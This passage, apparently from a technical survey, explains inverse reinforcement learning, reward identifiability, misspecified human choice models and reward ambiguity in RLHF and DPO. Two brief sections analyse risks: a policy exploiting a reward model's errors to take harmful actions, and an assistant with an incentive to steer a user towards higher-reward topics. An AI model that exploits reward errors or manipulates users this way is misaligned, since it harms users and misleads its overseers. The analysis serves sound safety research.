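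This is the earlier normalisation in which the average reward under ν is zero in every state. If the reward also depends on the next state, averaging it over next states removes the extra freedom this dependence adds.

For the two-state agent, if ν takes both actions equally often, the first step turns log π into 0.637 and −0.637 in state 1, and 0.056 and −0.056 in state 2. Dividing these values by the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.905, gives 0.704, −0.704, 0.062 and −0.062. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also halves the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. The table compares three rewards with log π in this way.

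| Reward compared with log π | Raw distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| The equivalent reward with v(1) = 4, v(2) = 0 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Ten times log π | 17.08 | 0 |
| −1.498 and −0.335 in state 1, −0.805 and −0.582 in state 2 | 1.81 | 1 |

The reward in the last row is the closest to log π by raw distance, but it ranks every pair of policies incorrectly. I constructed it by subtracting twice the standardised reward from log π.

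Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They also prove upper and lower bounds on the loss in true reward from switching to a policy that the estimated reward ranks at least as high. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The constants in the bounds depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10 percent.

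An earlier measure, EPIC, does not use the transition probabilities, so it is convenient when they are unknown. However, it cannot exclude reward differences that apply only to next states that never occur. Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for STARC. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

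In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the distance between rewards had to be estimated from samples. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was zero, had an estimated distance of 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards as expected, so I would trust such estimates for comparing rewards but not as absolute measures of error.

STARC ignores scale, so it suits a machine that maximises the reward, but a STARC distance of zero doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of a logit agent's choices.

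### Planning with a penalty for uncertainty

So far ε has bounded the error everywhere. With finite data, the error is usually much larger for rare actions than for common ones. An ordinary planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, which can be high only because its error is large and positive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an extreme case, where a program initialises its action values at random and then selects an action that never occurs in the data because its random value was high.

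*Pessimistic* planning subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from each estimated value, with larger penalties where there is less data. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 1.0 from 10,000 observations, another has 1.5 from four observations, and the penalty is 2 divided by the square root of the number of observations. The penalised values are 0.98 and 0.50, so the planner chooses the first action. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that can gather new data usually adds a bonus for uncertainty instead, so that it tries unfamiliar actions and learns about them. A planner with a fixed record cannot correct an overestimated value by trying the action and observing the result.

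The penalty has a precise advantage, which we can see in a single choice. Suppose every estimated value is within Γ of the truth. Let b be the action with the highest penalised value and a* the truly best action. Then

true value of b ≥ penalised value of b ≥ penalised value of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2Γ(a*).

With the penalty, the loss is at most 2Γ(a*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best action. Without it, the bound is Γ(a*) + Γ(b), which also depends on the uncertainty about the action b that the planner picks. Over many periods, a pessimistic planner likewise needs good coverage only of the states and actions that the best policy visits.

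### From a person's choices to a pessimistic plan

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) combines pessimistic planning with the logit model. The data are n records of one person making H decisions in a row. The person follows the logit rule and discounts the future by γ. The planner aims to maximise the undiscounted total of the person's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Both the reward and the average value of the next state are weighted sums of d known features.

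The algorithm works in three stages:

1. For each of the H steps, it finds the action values that make the recorded choices most likely, with Q(s,a₀) = 0 for a reference action a₀. It also computes each state's value as the average of its action values under the estimated policy. (This V is lower than the log-sum by the entropy of the policy, because it leaves out the shocks.)
2. It subtracts γ times the estimated value of the recorded next state from each action value, and regresses the result on the features. The fitted values are the estimated rewards.
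3. It plans backwards from the last step. At each step it adds the estimated reward to the estimated future value, subtracts a penalty, and takes the action with the highest result.

Li and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated policy falls as 1/n, with no exponential factor. The squared error in the action values has an extra factor of e^(2H), because action values can reach H and rare actions magnify errors.

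The exponential factor carries over to the reward. With high probability, and ignoring a smaller term, the error in the estimated reward of every action in every state is at most

constant × U(s,a) × (1 + γ) H e^H |A| d √log(nH/δ),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails and U(s,a) measures how unfamiliar the action is. If every state–action pair has its own feature, U(s,a) is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair occurs in the record. An action that the person took 99 times in that state has a U of 0.1, and one that the person never took has a U of 1. The planner's penalty is proportional to U.

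The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

constant × (1 + γ) |A| d^(3/2) H² e^H √log(dHn/δ) / √n.

This bound is the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The path has H steps, and each penalty contains |A|dHe^H. If the record covers the best policy well, the average U along the path is at most about √(d/n).

Good coverage means that the record contains at least some fixed fraction of the relevant data that n runs of the best policy would have produced. The constant in the bound grows as one over the square root of that fraction. Suppose success requires the right action ten times in a row, and the person takes it 80 percent of the time. Only 11 percent of the records then follow the best path to the end, so the bound is about three times as large as it would be with records of the best policy.

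Li and colleagues compare their bound with one for pessimistic planning when the data include the rewards, which they quote as proportional to dH²/√n. They describe their own bound as almost matching it, apart from a factor of |A|e^H. In general, their bound also has an extra √d. Both bounds fall as 1/√n, but at H = 10, e^H is about 22,000, and offsetting that factor would take about 485 million times as much data.

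Not seeing rewards may matter much less than this factor implies. The factor allows for actions so bad that the person almost never takes them, but a planner often needs to know only that such an action is bad, not how bad. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better proof or method could remove the factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses a similar exponential factor in learning from pairwise comparisons by letting the learner collect new comparisons during learning. Someone with only a fixed record of past choices can't do this.

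### A reference action that has to be an exit

Li and colleagues say that setting Q(s,a₀) = 0 does not affect their further analysis. It does restrict which problems the theorems cover, because they also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. By definition,

Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s')|s,a₀].

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if their sum is zero, both are zero. If γ is positive, every state the person can reach through a₀ therefore has a value of zero.

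The restriction doesn't stop there. The value of such a state is an average of its action values, none of which is negative, and the logit rule gives every action a positive probability. So every action value in that state must be zero too. Repeating the argument for the next state, and the one after it, shows that the person can never earn anything again after taking a₀. The reference action must be an exit into a part of the problem where nothing matters. (If V were the log-sum instead, it would be at least log |A| in every state, and with two or more actions the assumptions would contradict each other at every step before the last.)

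Leaving a market for good might fit this description, but servicing a bicycle does not. Servicing leads to a smooth bicycle, so to fit the description, a smooth bicycle would have to be worthless. The cyclist would then ride and service a smooth bicycle equally often, but she services it on only about 17 percent of Mondays.

An analyst could give up the limits on rewards and treat Q(s,a₀) = 0 as a pure normalisation. The recovered reward then differs from the true one by a potential, with c(s) = −Q(s,a₀). This would be harmless if the planner discounted the future as the person does. But Li and colleagues' planner doesn't discount, so the potential no longer cancels. Over a whole path it adds

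c(s₁) + (1 − γ)(c(s₂) + c(s₃) + … + c(s_H)),

where s₁ is the starting state and each later c is the one for that step. The starting state is the same for every policy, but the later ones are not. When γ is below 1, the planner therefore receives a false bonus or penalty for each later state it visits.

For example, suppose a worker can take a job that earns 0.6 today and nothing tomorrow, or train today for nothing and earn 1 tomorrow whatever he does then. He gives tomorrow half the weight of today, so the job is worth 0.6 to him and training is worth 0.5. A planner who weighs both days equally should choose training, which is worth 1 to the planner, over the job, which is worth 0.6. But the worker's choices tomorrow reveal no preference among tomorrow's actions, so setting the value of one of them to zero makes all of tomorrow's rewards zero. The recovered rewards then show only the worker's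 preference of 0.1 for the job. A planner who uses them chooses the job and loses 0.4, and more data would not correct the error.

The theorems still hold for problems with a true exit, or for a person who ignores the future. If γ is 1, they hold even without the limits on rewards, because the extra terms vanish. Otherwise, the analyst needs a reason to believe the normalisation before using a different discount factor, just as when the environment changes.

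### When a low average error is not enough

Machine learning researchers often test a learned reward on examples like those it was trained on, and report the average error. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of average error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward can stay within that level and still lead to a very bad policy.

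Suppose one harmful action makes up one in 10,000 of the test examples, and its estimated reward is too high by 1. If all the other estimates are perfect, the average error on the test examples is 0.0001. But a policy that maximises the estimated reward may take the harmful action every time, and the average error over the actions it takes is then 1.

If every state–action pair accounts for at least a fraction p of the examples, the error on any one pair is at most the average error divided by p. With p = 1/10,000, the average error must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that no single error exceeds 0.1. The bound does not limit errors on state–action pairs that never occur in the examples.

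Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist when training penalises the machine for departing from a reference policy, as is common for language models. With the usual form of penalty, the machine multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales, where r̂ is the action's estimated reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes the harmful action once in 10,000 times. Suppose also that the other actions all have the same estimated reward, and the harmful action's is 1 higher. The machine then takes the harmful action 0.07 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 69 percent of the time at β = 0.1.

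Several later papers examine this shift between the training data and what the machine goes on to do. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated value using the reward's error on the training data and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from those data. We can see how the two combine by letting w be the ratio of an action's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the training data. The error under the new policy is then at most

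√(average of w²) × √(average squared error), with both averages over the training data.

If the machine always takes the harmful action, the first factor is 100 and the second is 0.01, so the error is again 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward that the resulting policy earns, rather than by the model's prediction error.

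A machine that only imitates the agent avoids much of this difficulty because it mostly encounters situations in the record. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their 1/n guarantee for imitation without assuming that the agent visits every state. The difficulty arises when the machine uses the reward to do better than the agent, because it must then act differently from the agent.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to the training examples that the current policy would be more likely to produce. In experiments on summarising text and training chatbots, retraining after every few updates gave significantly better results than the baseline methods. The method requires the probability that the original policy would produce each training example. It cannot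 reweight examples that nobody collected, so it does not protect against errors in situations missing from the record.

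## What happens when people do not choose by the logit rule?

The error bounds so far assume that the person chooses by the logit rule, with the discount factor and transition probabilities that the analyst has written down. The true reward is then one of the rewards that fit the choices, and a good normalisation or a second environment can identify it. If the assumption is wrong, the true reward may not fit the choices, in which case no normalisation can select it.

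A good fit is not evidence that people choose by the logit rule. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, whatever γ and P the analyst assumes, a logit model with some reward can exactly reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The model therefore fits someone who procrastinates or misreads a map as well as it fits a perfect logit agent. The data can contradict the model only if the analyst restricts the reward, for instance to a few features, or requires one reward to fit several environments.

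### Two identical buses

A commuter drives on half her working days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. Under Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the new bus can't change the odds between the car and the red bus, which stay at one to one. The blue bus is as good as the red one, so the logit model predicts a share of one third for each of the three options. Much more plausibly, she still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. Gerard Debreu made an objection of this kind in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

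The logit derivation assumes that each option has its own independent shock, which is wrong when two of the options are buses. Heavy shopping or a lost bus pass makes both buses less attractive, so the second bus rarely offers a traveller anything that the first did not.

Suppose an analyst fits the logit model to shares of one half for the car and one quarter for each bus. The log-odds of each bus against the car are log(0.25/0.5), so he estimates her reward for each bus as log 2, or 0.69, lower than for the car, although she likes all three equally. If the company withdraws the blue bus, he forecasts that she will drive on 67 percent of days, when she will actually drive on 50 percent. The choice of normalisation does not affect forecasts about removing an option, so this error comes from the wrong noise model.

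Economists often fix this with a *nested logit* model, which groups similar options. With τ = 1, the group of buses has the value λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how separate the shocks within the group are. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit model. At λ = 0.5 the commuter takes a bus on 59 percent of days, and this share approaches 50 percent as λ approaches zero. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, and he needs to see her choices both before and after the second bus arrives to identify λ. The later shares alone fit both a λ near zero with buses as good as the car and λ = 1 with the value of each bus lowered by log 2.

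### The assumed noise does much of the work

In a one-off choice between A and B, the probability of choosing A is F(d), where d is the reward gap and F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two shocks. Observed choices give only this probability, so the analyst has to assume F to recover d. This is why Magnac and Thesmar's theorem requires a known distribution of shocks.

The table shows how much this matters. Each entry is the reward gap implied by a given share of choices for A, divided by the gap implied by an 80 percent share, so the entries do not depend on the unit of reward. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped but occasionally produces enormous shocks.

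| Share choosing A | Logit | Normal difference | Cauchy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 3.7 | 231 |

Different assumed error distributions give nearly the same reward estimates for options that people choose fairly often. When someone almost never takes an option, the estimate of how bad it is depends mainly on the assumed tail of the distribution. More observations of the same choice give a more precise estimate of how often the person takes the option, but no information about the tail.

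In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok studied the reverse case, in which the payoffs are known but the distribution of the noise is not specified. They considered games in which each player responds noisily to the others, and found that any pattern of behaviour in any such game can be explained by some noise distribution, even under strong restrictions on the noise. So an analyst can explain any choices by fixing either the reward or the noise and adjusting the other. If a price changes by known amounts and people value money in proportion to its amount, the share choosing A at each price reveals the shape of F. Without such variation, the analyst has to assume the shape.

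### A wrong discount factor

Suppose the two-state agent ignores the future, so its true γ is 0, and its true reward for staying is 0 in both states. It stays 80 percent of the time in state 1 and 50 percent in state 2. Its true reward for switching is therefore −1.386 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 and correctly sets the reward for staying to zero still infers rewards of −1.856 and 0.470 for switching out of states 1 and 2. In his model, switching out of state 2 leads to a less valuable state, so an agent that does so half the time must receive a positive reward for switching. If a coin toss then decides the next state, he again forecasts that the agent will stay 86 and 38 percent of the time. The agent still stays 80 and 50 percent of the time, because it never cared about the next state.

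The true rewards do not fit the observed choices at γ = 0.5. An agent with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 would stay 75 percent of the time in state 1 and 57 percent in state 2. One reward that does fit, log π, has the right gaps within each state, but choosing it means assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

The inferred reward for switching in state 2 is 0.470 × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor the analyst assumes. It is 4.2 at γ = 0.90 and 8.9 at γ = 0.95. When the agent is patient, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor can double an estimated reward.

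### False beliefs about where actions lead

Suppose a signpost at a fork in a forest points the wrong way. Visitors' reward for reaching the viewpoint is 3 higher than for reaching the car park. With τ = 1, 95 percent of them take the path marked "viewpoint", which leads to the car park. Each visitor comes only once, so nobody learns that the sign is wrong. An analyst who knows where the paths lead, and assumes that the visitors know too, infers that they prefer the car park by 3.

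In the formula for the reward, P should be the transition probabilities that the person believes. Observed states and actions can be used to estimate the actual probabilities, which match the believed ones only if the person's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust describe both literatures as assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so a person with false beliefs can satisfy this assumption while an analyst who uses the actual probabilities recovers the wrong reward.

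Short-sighted planning produces similar mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, describes a grid with a nearby reward at the bottom and a more distant one at the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom because the top is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes her planning is noisy but far-sighted concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

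In random decision problems and a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues also compared inference that models the demonstrator's actual type of irrationality with inference that always assumes noisy rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Rewards were even easier to infer from some irrational demonstrators than from rational ones, provided that the observer knew the type of irrationality.

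### Which mistakes leave the ranking of policies intact?

An analyst might accept a wrong reward if it still ranks policies correctly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out when every reward the analyst might infer ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same optimal policies. They suppose that the analyst has unlimited observations of the person's choices but assumes the wrong choice rule.

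An analyst who assumes the logit model will infer a reward that orders all policies correctly only if the person also follows the logit rule, possibly at a different temperature. Of the changes to a reward that preserve the order of all policies, only multiplying it by a positive number affects a logit agent's choices, and that has the same effect as changing the temperature.

The Bayesian model of Ramachandran and Amir, which applies the softmax to the ordinary Q, is equally sensitive to departures from its choice rule when the analyst needs the order of all policies. If the analyst needs only the optimal policies, the model recovers them correctly for anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often, whatever the other probabilities are. The logit model does not guarantee this, because a logit agent's most frequent action need not be the best one for a noiseless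 agent. For example, the cyclist rides a worn bicycle 53 percent of the time, although a noiseless planner would service it. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from that assumption.

None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities, or to a wrong discount factor unless actions make no difference to the next state. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct values for these parameters would give nearly correct rankings. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the error by STARC distance and finds no such guarantee. However small the error in the discount factor, the worst-case distance is at least about 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated rewards.

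We can see how by adapting the paper's example. A traveller can go straight to her destination for a reward of 0, or detour through a stop, earning 905 on the way there and −1,000 on the way out. If her discount factor is 0.91, the detour is worth 905 − 910 = −5, so she tends to avoid it. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.90 concludes that the detour is worth −5 at that factor, but with her true rewards it would be worth 905 − 900 = +5. This reversal requires two huge rewards that almost cancel, and I doubt many real problems contain them.

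Small errors in the policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Someone who takes A 50.1 percent of the time prefers A, and someone who takes it 49.9 percent of the time prefers B, so their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1 although their choices barely differ. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help, because a large potential can make a reward big without affecting any choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such sensitivity to scale is hard to avoid. If choices changed continuously with the reward but ignored its scale, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave behaviour unchanged, so every reward would have to produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero.

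These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards could remove the bad pairs, provided the true reward is still allowed.

### A more hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) restrict the reward to a formula with unknown parameters θ that the data determine uniquely. They measure the gap between the assumed policy and the real one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

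Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred θ. For any record of actions and any assumed model, there is a person whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every θ, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred θ exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. The proof constructs a person who has a spike of probability at each recorded action, but only for certain values of θ. A spike can be narrow enough to hold almost no probability and still dominate the likelihood. Hong and colleagues think that real people are unlikely to have spikes exactly at the recorded actions.

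The second theorem rules out such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies.

Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter guarantee for the recovered reward.

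The guarantee depends heavily on c. In a one-off logit choice where θ is the reward gap, the curvature c is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0099 when the person takes one action 99 percent of the time. The multiplier 2/c rises from 8 to about 200, so the bound is weakest where the person chooses most consistently. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

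For two kinds of mistake they bound the divergence itself. A wrong discount factor contributes at most

2|A|R × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where R is the largest possible reward, and there is a similar bound for false beliefs about transitions. With two actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 20. Mistaking an even split for a 99-to-1 split is a divergence of only 1.6, so the formula gives the direction of the effect better than its size.

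Hong and colleagues ran experiments to measure the size of the reward error. On three small grids, a simulated person could walk to a goal with an unknown reward above 1 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1, with a 30 percent chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were too impatient. The researchers computed the policies exactly, so there was no sampling error. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and inferred the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. These pilots misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning. In all these tests, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward.

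Ten people played a simplified Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights, then changed the assumed model of the players in steps from near-perfect flying to this imitation policy. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the assumed model approached the imitation policy.

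This is encouraging for tasks with one or two unknown numbers, but it is weaker evidence for rewards with a free value in every state, because the uniqueness assumption removes potentials from the start. In the human test, the assumed model moved directly towards the imitated policy, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may move it in some other direction. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* also criticises Hong and colleagues for using ordinary distance between rewards instead of a measure like STARC. I don't think the two groups contradict each other, because Skalse and Abate allow any reward and look for the worst case, while Hong and colleagues study averages over a narrow family.

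### Can behaviour separate wants from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that one can't fix a wrong model of human choice by learning the model and the reward together from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has to infer p and R.

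Every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward R there is a planner (a map from rewards to policies) that ignores R and always produces the observed behaviour. A machine that has to act without knowing R therefore risks at least half of the worst possible loss, by a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because for any R there is also a planner that produces whatever the person does there.

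Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit the data, doesn't rule out useless pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner p to the reward R produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. A few extra lines of code then turn the policy into a useless pair. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs the policy with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

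If a planner p with reward R explains the behaviour, so does a planner that works against its own reward, paired with −R, and this second description is only slightly longer. The logit model contains the same ambiguity. Multiplying the reward and the temperature τ by the same positive k leaves choices unchanged, and the algebra also works for k = −1. An agent with a negative temperature most often takes the action with the lowest value, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with the opposite reward. Analysts exclude this case by requiring τ to be positive, which is an assumption about people that their choices alone cannot confirm.

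In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proof, that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. Their first reason is that it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their second is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves when the order of the questions changes.

Critics of the comparison of program lengths object that if human behaviour really does come from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for the policy may already contain both. The useless pairs would then include the true pair as a component and be slightly longer than it. Defenders reply that a brain need not store a reward in any such form. The critics' objection somewhat weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the reversal of signs, because the pair (p, R) and its reverse have nearly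 the same length however the brain works.

Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since the laws of physics can also be rewritten with two reversals that cancel, and nobody accepts that conclusion. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that choosing between two physical theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference, whereas a machine that tries to satisfy the person would do opposite things under R and −R. *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we attribute preferences to people to find out what they want and help them get it, which is a different purpose from predicting them.

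I find the reply about physics convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude only that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational that do not come from the behaviour itself. People routinely agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The logit rule is one, since under it people more often do what is better for them.

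### Learning the biases as well

Researchers who estimate biases from data have to make such assumptions. The most direct way is to specify the bias and estimate only its strength from the data. Skalse and Abate cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues (2016) on agents whose impatience is greatest for immediate rewards, and by Sumeet Singh and colleagues (2018) on agents who care about risk. This approach works if researchers specify the right biases. The exclusion restrictions that identify present bias are a stricter version of it, because they specify which changes in the world can't affect today's reward.

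Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner without specifying its biases. One of their methods starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to learn biases across similar tasks without prior knowledge. An analyst can also learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is known, then use that planner in a task where the reward is unknown. This assumes that people make the same mistakes in both.

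Recent work looks at narrower sources of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers attention from behaviour. It builds on research in which people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, and habits and the layout of the scene affect what that picture includes. A driver who passes very close to a parked van may not mind the risk, or may not have taken the van into account, but the standard method allows only the first explanation.

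*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption, shared by earlier work on human errors, that a person's policy stays fixed. Suppose a beginner picks the better of two options in 50 percent of her first 50 attempts and 90 percent of her next 50. Under the logit rule, the pooled share of 70 percent implies a reward gap of 0.85, while her later choices alone imply a gap of 2.20. The paper infers the reward from the choices of a person who is still improving, using weaker assumptions than that she is noisily optimal or always picks what has worked best so far. It still has to assume that she is learning to get what she wants, because steady improvement at one task looks the same as steady deterioration at the opposite task.

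## What can observed choices tell a machine about human values?

Companies that build chatbots collect human choices to infer what people value. They show a rater a prompt and two answers, ask which answer is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the rater's choice. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

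The usual reward model is the logit rule with two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x,y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(x,y₁)) / (exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))).

The prompt is the state, and the answer is the action. Each comparison is a single choice, so there is no discount factor. Developers fix the temperature at 1. The probability of choosing one answer over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training a reward model therefore amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

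### Scores for different prompts

Because only differences in reward count, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, and the amount can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It proves that equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and lead to the same chatbot after training.

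Their method, DPO for short, makes use of this freedom. As we saw, the usual penalty for departing from a reference model, with weight β, makes the best policy multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the sum that the rescaling divides by. Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, because it runs over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers. Rafailov and colleagues therefore drop it, write the rater's choice probabilities in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities, and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. They need no separate reward model. In their test on summarising forum posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61 percent of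 the time, against 57 percent for the standard method.

Dropping the last term selects the equivalent reward for which Z(x) is 1 at every prompt. Every prompt then has a value of zero, just as every state did under log π. Some earlier developers instead made the average reward zero for each prompt, which is again the condition on a reference policy. Others subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which then serves as the reference action. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, β is 1, and raters prefer the first answer 80 percent of the time. The scores are 0.47 and −0.92 under DPO, 0.69 and −0.69 with a zero average, and 1.39 and 0 if the second answer is the human-written one.

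Such a condition is easy to mistake for a discovery. The probabilities of every policy add up to one, including those of the two-state agent, whose choices fit infinitely many rewards. This requirement therefore cannot remove the ambiguity, although *LC-ERD* (2026), which infers rewards from a language model's own word-by-word probabilities, argues that it does.

The level doesn't matter for choosing an answer to a given prompt. Nor does it matter when a developer compares two chatbots on the same prompts, because it shifts both average scores equally. It does matter if the developer makes the chatbot refuse whenever its best answer scores below some minimum, or compares this month's average score with last month's when users have started asking about different things.

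The function of the prompt that the comparisons leave free could matter a good deal for an assistant that works with one person for months and has some influence over what she asks next. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a system that adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to steer its user towards contexts with higher rewards. Which contexts those are depends on the free function. If good answers to maths homework happen to score 3 and good travel plans −1, the assistant gains by steering her towards homework. Under another reward that fits the raters' choices equally well, it would gain by steering her towards travel.

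Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this and shows that it can improve the quality of the data, because the gaps between answers tend to be larger. If there were enough of these comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant would remain free. It is less clear what the result would mean. A rater choosing between a good recipe and a muddled explanation of a tax form presumably judges how well each answers its prompt, not whether cooking or filling in the form would benefit the user more.

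The size of a reward gap is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both the strength of the raters' preference and the noise in their judgements. Suppose 95 percent of raters agree on which of two sentences is grammatical, and 60 percent agree on which of two answers about end-of-life care is better. The logit model's fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, though the raters may care far more about the second question.

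### One reward for many raters

In practice, many raters contribute a few comparisons each, and the developer fits a single reward to all of them. Suppose half the raters have a reward gap of 4 in favour of answer A and the other half a gap of 4 in favour of B. Each rater picks her favourite 98 percent of the time, but A wins only half of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is zero, as it would be if every rater were indifferent between A and B.

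Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80 percent of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather read something else, the fitted reward is 1.39 higher for leaving the grant out. But suppose that reading about it lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 and raises a low-income student's by 10. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

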